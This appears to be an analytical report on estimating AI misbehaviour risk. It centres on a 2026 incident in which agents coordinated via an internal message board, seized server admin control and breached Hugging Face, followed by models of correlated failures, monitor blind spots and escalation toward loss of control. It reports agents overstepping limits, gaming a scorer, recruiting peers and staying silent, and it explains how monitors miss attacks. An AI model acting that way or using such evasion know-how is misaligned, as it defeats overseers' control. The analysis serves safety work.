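The trouble began in training on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. The note was on an internal server from which agents fetched software packages. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had used it to help one another reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this.

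On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff replaced the server, which erased the messages. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

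The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. On July 8, some of them built a new message board on the replacement server by creating folders whose names were messages. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A few acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

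On July 10, an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. It posted them to the board. The attack grew quickly the next day, and about 700 agents joined it. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

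Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it on July 17 as a customer, to check whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. An alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation on July 19. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

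OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents had already worked out the answers that would earn a pass, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

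### Shared causes and spread

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the attackers also faced the same kind of obstacle. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

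Some agents had the same idea without communicating. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because the readers were copies of the writers.

Other behaviour spread from agent to agent. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task but continued partly because its peers were doing it. If 20,000 agents were running, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, compared with over 90% of the agents on the board.

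That gap overstates the influence of the messages. Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have been easier to persuade than other agents. Either way, an assessor shouldn't treat 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence about the model's propensity, because most of them joined one event.

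The beta-factor model fits this event only partly. It describes a cause that affects every copy, but most of the agents never found the board. It also leaves out recruitment, which raises the average number of copies that act. If each copy that acts draws in 0.5 others on average, each initial case leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases in total. With 0.9 the total is ten, and with more than one the behaviour can spread through the whole group.

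Dependence also makes it less likely that at least one honest copy will raise the alarm. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting people and none that tried. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been about 2 in a million. The copies may have shared a tendency to stay quiet, or a situation that discouraged reporting, since some saw no way to reach a human. One agent refused to join the attack because it recognised the activity as malicious.

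Evidence from other companies is mixed. Anthropic says that each of the real-world attacks by its own models that it disclosed in July involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate. In AISI's July tests, by contrast, agents reused accounts that earlier agents had created. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report also describes a milder episode in which agents refused to do parts of a task, and people noticed only when they reviewed the work by hand three days later.

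Anderson expects that a feature of a shared environment, such as a company's codebase, could make many agents misbehave at once, even if none has a lasting hidden goal. He considers Anthropic's August ratings of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks they underestimate the risk of widespread correlated failures. He also cites research that found it is currently easy to stop bad behaviour spreading between agents, though he suspects realistic spread is hard to simulate.

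### Influence on later models

Replacing the server on July 6 erased the messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the July 8 board came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. In one of that model's training runs, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Some tasks had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, which reinforced this behaviour in every later copy.

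A model can also leave behind material that another model uses. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator control. Six days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. METR did not examine whether the research model had produced training data for other models.

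Training data can carry traits that a reader wouldn't spot. Researchers have shown that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's preferences even from strings of numbers, mainly when both started from the same base model. Developers who remove every visibly bad example may still pass on a flaw.

A model could also pass flaws to its successor through code. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebases. Two of the eight pathways in Anthropic's reports, code backdoors and poisoned training data, involve a model using these channels deliberately, but an ordinary blind spot could pass through them too. An assessor who multiplies the failure probabilities of an old model and its successor as if they were independent could underestimate the chance that both fail, like an engineer who ignores the shared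 fuel tank.

### Estimating the dependence

A developer could estimate the correlation by running copies in batches. Each batch would share a prompt, a set of tools and perhaps a message channel, and these would differ between batches. If the average rate of misbehaviour is p and each batch has n copies, the number of copies that misbehave varies between batches as follows:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

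Here ρ is the correlation between two copies in the same batch, and for rare behaviour it is close to β. If a developer runs 100 batches of 100 copies and the behaviour occurs at an average rate of 1%, nearly every batch will contain between zero and four cases when the copies are independent. If the copies in a batch always act together, the developer should expect about 99 batches with no cases and one with 100.

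The evidence a clean test record provides also depends on the correlation. In the earlier case, 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each counted as only 100 runs, which corresponds to a ρ of 1. With ρ at 0.1, the last factor in the formula is 10.9, so the same 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 920 independent ones, and a clean record gives an upper bound of roughly 0.3% on the failure rate.

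The developer could separate spread from shared causes by opening the message channel in half of the batches and closing it in the others. Anthropic has run a similar experiment, giving 45 agents identical prompts, separate virtual machines and a shared forum, and asking them to find weaknesses in 15 open-source projects. It compared them with agents working separately. The experiment measured ability, and Anderson interprets the results as showing that agents found similar numbers of weaknesses in both arrangements for the same amount of computation. The developer could use the same design to count rule-breaking instead.

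Incident reports could supply the rest if they recorded both how many copies had the chance to join in and how many did. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether copies colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. But an incident involving a thousand copies is only one observation of a shared cause. To measure a trigger that appears in one setting in 10,000, a developer would need to test tens of thousands of different settings.

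### A monitor that shares the fault

If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. Suppose that a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose also that in 30% of cases the fault behind the action makes the monitor approve it. (The figures are invented.) The monitor then misses:

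0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Nearly four times as many harmful actions get through, and a second monitor running the same model would still miss the shared 30%.

Dependence also weakens Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch at least one of many attempts. The earlier figure of 99.5% for fifty attempts assumed that the monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each one. If all fifty copies use the same trick and the monitor has a 10% chance of recognising it, the chance of catching any of them is 10%.

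METR ran into this problem during its investigation. It had too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious code change with harmless-looking labels, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

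Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from a different family. This should make the two less likely to fail together, but it won't make their failures independent. In 2025, researchers compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

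A monitor from the same company can still be useful. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewing model in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript it tested. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what had happened, so they are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an attack nobody has seen yet.

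Developers could choose monitors by testing how often each one misses a particular agent's harmful actions, rather than by general accuracy. A monitor from another company might miss 20% of harmful actions when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, twice the copy's rate. If it shared the agent's fault in only 5% of cases, it would miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% overall, compared with 37% for the copy.

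## Whether an estimate carries over to the next model

When a developer measures how often a monitor misses an agent's harmful actions, the result is evidence about that agent and that monitor. The developer may replace either model within months, and an assessor must then decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

An AI model's failure rate is non-stationary, which means that it changes over time and past data may not describe the present system. A new model can differ from the last one in what it can do and in how readily it misbehaves. It may also respond differently to tests, in which case the assessor may mismeasure both. By contrast, when a plant replaces a worn pump with another of the same design, engineers can add the new pump's failures to the old record, and the estimate grows more precise with every year of operation.

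Suppose that a new model attempts something harmful half as often as its predecessor, but that its attempts succeed three times as often. The risk rises by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose also that the new model recognises tests more often, so that its measured rate of attempts is only a quarter of the old one. The assessor then gets 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and reports that the risk has fallen by a quarter. (The figures are invented.)

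### When one assessment can cover another model

Anthropic's (2025) pilot report mainly studied Claude Opus 4 but tried to make an argument that could also cover later models with similar abilities. It listed the claims the argument depends on and, for each, gave examples of events that would call it into question. Some of these events are specific enough for an assessor to check.

| What the argument assumes | What would call it into question |
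|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, unless the change was a very small patch |
| Tests would detect skill at deception | A new method cuts a model's failures on a sabotage test to less than half of Opus 4's |
| The audit suits the model's abilities | Reasoning improves by at least three months of progress at the early 2025 pace |
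| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Its measured skills peak early in fine-tuning and then decline without a clear explanation |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a sensitive setting |
| Progress is gradual | Fine-tuning uses at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes (practice attempts that earn a reward) |

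Anthropic defines a very small patch as one that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment and that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation. The limit is strict because even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Even without a new model, the argument would be in doubt if, for example, human experts stopped checking an important area of safety research or a major government began to rely heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions.

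Opus 4.1 met the conditions. Anthropic gave it a lighter audit and found no major new reason for concern. The audit included SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, both models recognised tests more often, and Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them. Anthropic had already released both when it finalised the report in October 2025, so the argument did not cover two of the company's newest models.

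The thresholds are judgement calls, since nobody thinks the risk jumps when the number of training episodes goes from 4.9 to five times the old figure. But a company under pressure to release a model would find a fixed number harder to argue around than a general promise to look again. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, kept most of the list and added a warning sign, a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena. Two months later, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview dropped the list. Anthropic said only that it was likely to redo the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change its overall assessment, so someone at the company has to judge which runs qualify.

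### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published four ratings of this kind of risk in less than a year.

| Date | Main models | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | "Very low but not negligible" | Unreliable on long tasks, poor at hiding its actions, no consistent dangerous goals, some monitoring |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Similar to Opus 4.5, which had shown no warning signs in wide use; clean audit |
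| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Better aligned, but more capable and more independent |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" | Recent incidents made Anthropic less certain |

In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but still rated it as riskier than any earlier one. The model was much better at programming and hacking, so it was better at getting around restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but it said that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones, and that it had to improve its safeguards faster to keep risk low.

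The August change had a more specific cause. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was mainly the AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's report appeared on 14 August but covered the period to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes. AISI ran the test between 25 and 28 July, after that period had ended. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described the analysis of the incident as under way. Raising the rating before the analysis is finished is sensible caution, but the rating could soon change again.

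The four ratings don't form a clean trend, because Anthropic changed what it was rating. The October 2025 report covered nine pathways to harm, including leaks of company secrets, and the February report covered eight. The April update covered six, because Anthropic left out the pathways that depend on outside use, as Mythos Preview was not on general release. From April, the threat model also excluded honest mistakes. Anthropic said in the pilot report that it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability, so nobody can calculate how large the step from "very low" to "low" was.

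### How much the old record should count

The February rating depended partly on experience with Opus 4.5. That model had been in wide use, and Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if it had been pursuing misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 resembled it in training and ability, so Anthropic thought the new model was unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic pointed out that this isn't a general argument for the safety of its future models. It works only when the developer has experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable and has given no significant early warning.

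The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so in April Anthropic gave the argument "less overall weight". It did not put a number on the weight. A simple formula shows how much depends on it. If an old model completed n₀ test runs without harmful behaviour and a new model completed n, an assessor can count each old run as a fraction w of a new one. The 95% upper bound on the new model's rate, which was about 3/n for a single clean record, becomes:

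upper bound ≈ 3 / (n + w × n₀)

Suppose that the old model had 10,000 clean runs and the new one has 500.

| Weight on the old runs | Equivalent clean runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (they count fully) | 10,500 | 0.029% |
| 0.1 (they count a tenth) | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0 (they don't count) | 500 | 0.6% |

The choice of weight changes the bound about twentyfold, and we can't tell from the clean runs which choice is right. If the new model misbehaved in one run in 1,000, more than three times the old model's upper bound, it would still have a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without an incident.

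The weight also limits how much a developer can learn from past models. Suppose it tests each new model 10,000 times and, with each release, cuts the weight of all earlier results to a tenth of what it was. The total evidence is then 10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + …, which never exceeds the equivalent of about 11,100 runs, however many models the company has built. Ten generations of identical pumps, each tested 10,000 times, would provide 100,000 runs.

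A developer has an incentive to give the earlier model's estimate a high weight, because this saves time and money on testing and makes the new model look safer. At a minimum, the developer could fix the weight before seeing the new results. A regulator or outside reviewer could go further and set the weight at zero unless the developer justifies a higher one. This default is cautious but often wasteful. For example, it would disregard the Opus 4 estimate when assessing Opus 4.1, even though Anthropic built Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4.

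Past releases could provide better evidence if developers ran the same tests on each model and its successor and published the results. Assessors could then see how well one model's rate had predicted the next model's. The accuracy of these predictions would probably vary by behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often complies with instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Assessors who had relied heavily on the earlier models' honesty results would have overestimated its honesty.

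In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had begun to roll out its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before. Anyone who had carried over a favourable assessment of GPT-6 Astra because the version number rose by only 0.1 would have missed the problem. Without comparable rates of out-of-scope behaviour for the two models, outsiders can't tell whether the newer one behaved worse or OpenAI tested it more strictly after the summer's incidents.

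### Errors in larger models and longer tasks

The mix of errors can change between models as well as the overall rate. An assessor who finds that one model's errors look random may want to assume the same of the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how that mix varies with the length of a task and the size of a model. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

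Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, its error is all bias. Variance is the inconsistent part, which is large when the model gives a different answer on each attempt. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

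The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more incoherent, although they were about equally accurate.

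The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and less often involve the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

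A split between random and consistent errors measured on short tasks therefore can't simply be reused for a larger model on long ones. In an invented example, the old model's error is 10%, of which 40% is random, and the new model's is 5%, of which 80% is random. The consistent part falls from 6% to 1%, but the random part stays at 4%. A filter that catches the old model's consistent errors would now be much less useful. Running a task several times and combining the answers would address a larger share of the remaining errors, and Hägele and colleagues found that this reduces error-incoherence.

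The result is only partly reassuring about schemers. The researchers could measure bias only where they had a target answer, and an average over many questions can hide a consistent goal that appears in a few situations. They also tested models from 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 continued for days, which is hard to describe as incoherent, although OpenAI had trained most of them to be persistent. Their interest in how the test was scored fits another of the study's conclusions, that research on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) becomes relatively more important.

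### Keeping an assessment current

In nuclear engineering, a living PRA is an assessment that analysts revise as the plant's design and operation change. AI developers could revise their assessments in the same way, but they would have to know when a revision is due.

A fixed schedule is simple and outsiders can check it, but model releases don't follow it. Anthropic's August report covered events up to mid-July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Triggers such as those in the pilot report respond to actual changes, but they depend on the developer noticing them. A trigger based on a test score stops working once models score close to the maximum. In its August assessment of Model 2, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in capability, according to Axios.

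A developer could set a date on which every estimate expires and list the events that would end it sooner. Outside reviews need similar rules. When Anthropic planned changes to the automated research section of its February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one. It also promised a further review if the final text contained other changes that materially affected its opinions.

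### The models that come next

Even an up-to-date assessment covers only the models that exist. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised this problem when Anthropic published its April update. He objected to a passage suggesting that the company had an achievable path to keeping risk low. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has one if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects. He defined an achievable path as one with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk from Anthropic below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance. He thought Anthropic would probably avoid causing a catastrophe but would take considerable risks.

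Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and within days it reworded the passage to say so. It now claims an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least those failures. The change resolves the complaint about wording and concedes much of its substance, since Anthropic no longer appears to promise anything about the failures of later models. In the same update, Anthropic says that a much more capable model with similar propensities would probably be riskier, and that success in keeping risks low is "far from guaranteed".

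Greenblatt's 2% and Anthropic's "very low" can both be right, because his figure is the total risk from all the models Anthropic will build on the way to powerful AI. As an invented example, suppose the first of eight models carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. If better safeguards keep the risk at that level for every later model, the total is about 0.08%. If the risk doubles with each release, the total is about 2.5%, and about half of it comes from the last model. An accurate assessment of the first model would be the same in either case.

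Mowshowitz regrets that the August report doesn't project future risk, although it does cover the ways today's models could make later ones misaligned. He accepts that a 186-page report has to stop somewhere. To project future risk, an assessor would need to estimate how fast the risk grows from one model to the next, which would require rating several successive models with the same method and list of pathways.

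## Modeling escalation over time

Projections of risk from one model to the next cover months, but a single attempt by an AI agent to get around its restrictions may be over in days or hours. The outcome depends on whether people react before the agent takes its next step. An ordinary event tree represents this dependence on timing poorly.

### What a static tree leaves out

An event tree usually includes each barrier only once. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists two limitations: the analyst fixes the order of events in advance, and the tree doesn't explicitly show the effects of timing. These constraints make it hard to model a system that moves back and forth between states, such as an agent that fails to open a locked server, returns to its task and tries again the next day.

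Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, also criticised how these trees treat people. Analysts enter an operator's mistake much as they would a hardware failure, for example as "crew fails to lower the pressure in time", which leaves out what the crew did instead and how the plant responded. Acosta and Siu noted that PRA models therefore rarely identify situations in which operators turn off a safety system they need, as happened at Three Mile Island. Siu, in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives two more examples, Chernobyl, where operators disabled an automatic shutdown signal, and Fukushima, where they closed off a passive cooling system.

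Siu also warns against exaggerating the problem, because conventional analysts do consider timing. They separately estimate how long a crew has to act, then use that estimate to choose the probability that it acts in time. The earlier example of a security team that responds in time in only half of cases works this way. This shortcut is less reliable when the time available depends on what has already happened. Aldemir (2008), in a survey of alternatives, reports that estimated accident frequencies can be quite sensitive to the order and exact timing of failures and human actions.

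### Dynamic event trees

A dynamic event tree can branch at many points in time. A program simulates the system step by step, working out what could happen next and following each possibility separately. Acosta and Siu list five things the analyst must supply. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Input | What the analyst decides | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Branching set | Which variables can split a sequence | Whether the agent has administrator access, and whether staff have noticed |
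| System state | Everything that affects the next branch | Also the passwords it holds and the hours since the last review |
| Branching rules | When a split can happen | Every hour |
| Expansion rules | When to stop following a sequence | Staff shut the agent down, or the sequence becomes extremely unlikely |
| Quantification tools | How to calculate the state and the probabilities | A simulation of the network and the security team |

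Two systems that can each work or fail give the tree four branches after one step, sixteen after two, and about 280 trillion after a day of hourly steps. Analysts therefore drop unlikely sequences and merge similar ones. Dropping unlikely sequences is riskier with an agent that plans, because the agent may choose a sequence that would almost never happen by accident.

Nuclear analysts can simulate a reactor because they understand how heat and water behave, but nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI agent behaves. A developer could instead run the agent itself in a copy of the company's network, though the agent might recognise the copy as a test.

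### A race between escalation and detection

A Markov model is much simpler. It needs a list of states, a starting state and the rates at which the system moves between states. It assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, regardless of how the system got there or how long it has been there.

Escalation can be described with four states. In normal operation, agents do only what they are allowed to do. In unauthorised activity, an agent has exceeded its permissions. In established presence, it has a foothold, such as a second copy of itself, that would survive if staff stopped the original. In irreversible loss, people can no longer regain control. From either middle state, the agent can escalate to the next state, or staff can detect it and restore normal operation.

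Suppose that escalation happens at a rate of 0.1 a day and detection at 0.5 a day. (All the rates here are invented.) The chance that escalation comes first is its share of the combined rate:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6

The agent has to win this race twice, so an episode of unauthorised activity ends in irreversible loss with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If the agent acts five times faster, it passes each stage with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4, nine times the original probability. With four such episodes a year, the expected number of irreversible losses rises from about 0.1 a year to one a year. If detection also became five times faster, the probability would return to 1/36, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

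A simpler test compares average times. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) requires the expected detection delay plus the reaction time to be shorter than the time an agent needs to drift to a forbidden boundary. In its example, a trading agent would take 20 units of time to reach the boundary, and detection would take about 3.5. The four-state model easily passes this test, since detection takes two days on average and escalation takes ten, yet at each stage one agent in six still escalates before it is detected. This happens because some escalations in a Markov model occur almost at once, whereas drift at a steady speed takes a predictable time.

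### Counting attempts instead of days

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies the same reasoning to an agent's successive attempts at a task. An attempt can end the run in approved completion, in a safe stop (the agent gives up or asks a person) or in an escape from its permitted scope. A monitor may also end the run. Otherwise the agent tries again. If the chance of escape on each attempt is e and the chance that the run ends in any way is h, the probability of escape within K attempts is:

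F(K) = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With unlimited attempts this becomes e/h, the same kind of share as the 1/6 above. Suppose e is 1% and h is 6%. The long-run chance of escape is then 1/6, but a limit of five attempts reduces it to 4.4%, and a sixth would raise it to 5.2%. A developer willing to accept 5% could therefore allow five attempts.

The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. Suppose that the 6% consists of 1% escape, 3% completion, 1% safe stopping and 1% intervention by a monitor. If the agent can't complete the task, the other three endings are equally likely, so the long-run probability of escape doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. From OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face incident, Bouke calculates that unauthorised coordination was about 47 times as common on tasks no model had solved as on the others. Making it easier to stop should help. Bouke cites a benchmark in which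 an option to abort cut cheating from 54% to 9%.

Bouke also splits the chance of escape on each attempt into propensity and opportunity, but the two aren't fully separate, since an agent that runs into a barrier may change what it tries next.

### Waiting for a good moment

A constant rate means that an agent is as likely to act in one hour as in any other, whatever is happening around it. An agent that waits for a good moment doesn't have a constant rate, because it might do nothing for weeks and then act within minutes of a monitor going offline.

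Waiting can also make the agent harder to catch. Suppose good moments to escalate arrive at 0.1 a day, so the average escalation rate is unchanged, but the agent does nothing suspicious in between and the detection rate falls to 0.01 a day. The agent now passes each stage 91% of the time and both stages 83% of the time, up from 3%. An assessor who combined this agent's escalation rate with a detection rate measured on clumsier agents would badly underestimate the risk.

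Waiting is also risky for the agent, because its run may end or its developer may replace the model. An agent that knows its time is limited may be more likely to act as the end approaches. Bouke warns that if agents know their budget, results obtained under one limit on attempts may not apply to another.

### What changes after a detection

In the four-state model, every detection returns the system to the same normal operating state. In practice, the agent, its copies or its successors may adapt. For example, OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days of staff erasing the old one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) predicts that adversarial systems will prepare countermeasures against containment, so it recommends keeping each containment measure in place until checks confirm that the threat is over.

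Early incidents can also make later ones less dangerous. Kee and Cheng, in *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, argue that this is normal in nuclear plants, where tests and inspections reveal most faults and staff correct them before an emergency. The table shows this effect over twelve episodes of unauthorised activity, starting from the original rates.

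| After the first detection | Chance of irreversible loss in each later episode | Chance over all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.8% | 29% |
| Staff detect agents twice as fast | 0.8% | 11% |
| Agents hide better, and detection takes twice as long | 8.2% | 62% |

An analyst can represent these changes by adding states such as "normal operation after one incident", each with its own rates. But the first incident gives little evidence about which row applies, and each added state requires more rates.

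### Letting the time in each state vary

A semi-Markov model drops the assumption of constant rates and gives each state its own distribution of waiting times. Throughout the next table, the average time is ten days to escalate and two days to detect.

| Time to escalate | Time to detect | Chance of passing one stage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Constant rate | 17% |
| Exactly ten days | Constant rate | 0.7% |
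| Constant rate | Exactly two days | 18% |

If an escalation always takes ten days, perhaps because the agent has a long job to finish, staff nearly always catch it first. The chance of passing both stages falls from 1 in 36 to about 1 in 22,000, even though the average times stay the same. The shape of the detection-time distribution matters much less here.

To choose between these rows, an assessor needs the length of each episode, including those that staff cut short. If staff stopped an agent after three days, the assessor still learns that it had not escalated by then. Kee and Cheng want nuclear analysts to model systems in this detail, and acknowledge that this would require time-dependent failure data, the distribution of repair times and measures of how well repairs work. For AI, the equivalents of repair data would be how long staff take to remove an agent and how often they miss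 part of what it left behind. The simulations would also need a lot of computing power, because rare events show up only in very large numbers of runs.

### Modeling the decision to move

A semi-Markov model still takes the agent's timing as an input. Game-based models are meant to derive that timing from what the agent wants and believes. The National Academies describe one in which a government and an insurgent group on the Philippine island of Mindanao each made a decision in every period. The analysts simulated three years and compared the results with what had happened.

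Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, a preprint written with substantial help from language models, applies the idea to the Hugging Face attack. The agents already had correct answers but believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. In the model, each agent chooses when to attack, if at all, to get around this check. Nobody attacks unless the agents' confidence that the check exists is above a threshold:

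threshold = hazard / (hazard + individual effect + collective effect)

The hazard is how dangerous agents think it is to attack, and the two effects measure how much one attacker, or all attackers together, could alter the record that the scorer examines. In an invented example where the hazard is 1, the individual effect is 1 and the collective effect is 2, agents attack only if they think the check is more than 25% likely. Tripling the hazard raises the threshold to 50%. A developer might be able to change the hazard without knowing exactly what the agents want.

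In the basic version of this model, each new attacker makes it more likely that someone will soon find a method everyone can use, so the others gain by waiting. Graber therefore doesn't explain the rush to join as a bank run, in which people act because others are acting. Graber's final explanation is that agents held different beliefs about the scorer, and a series of public discoveries lowered the threshold until most agents were above it.

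The model can't predict when those discoveries would happen, because about a dozen agents made them and Graber models only the hundreds who responded. This is a serious gap, since a risk assessor would most want to know when the attack would become possible. Graber also revised the model when it failed to match the record, so a good fit to this one incident is weak evidence that it would predict another.

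The incident's records are unusually detailed, including when each agent started and stopped running, first read from and wrote to the message board, and attacked. They don't show which agents received instructions from the coordinators, so Graber couldn't test whether those agents attacked earlier or more often than others. A game-based model also needs estimates of what agents believe, which may have to come from their written reasoning.

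### Stages without rates

Published work on loss of control often describes escalation without measuring its speed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, sort loss of control by severity and persistence. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control once a catalyst such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction appears. They decline to estimate likelihoods, but consider it highly likely that society would eventually face a loss-of-control threat.

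That conclusion holds in a Markov model if catalysts keep arriving at a constant rate. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catalyst is 63% over one century and 95% over three centuries. But if safeguards halved the rate every ten years, the chance would never exceed about 18%. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, which nobody has measured.

Experiments usually report rates per run. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents lost control in 49.3% of runs when their constraints had weakened and they had an unsafe opportunity, and in 60.7% when they were also under more pressure to reach their goal. An assessor can't use these figures directly in a model of escalation, because the chance per step also depends on the length of the run. If nothing else could end a run, 49.3% would correspond to a 6.6% chance at each step in a run of ten steps but 1.3% in a run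 of fifty.

Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. No evaluation reported everything needed to estimate his model. For example, 79 evaluations counted running out of attempts as a failure, so their results don't show whether the agent would have stopped safely or escaped if it had continued.

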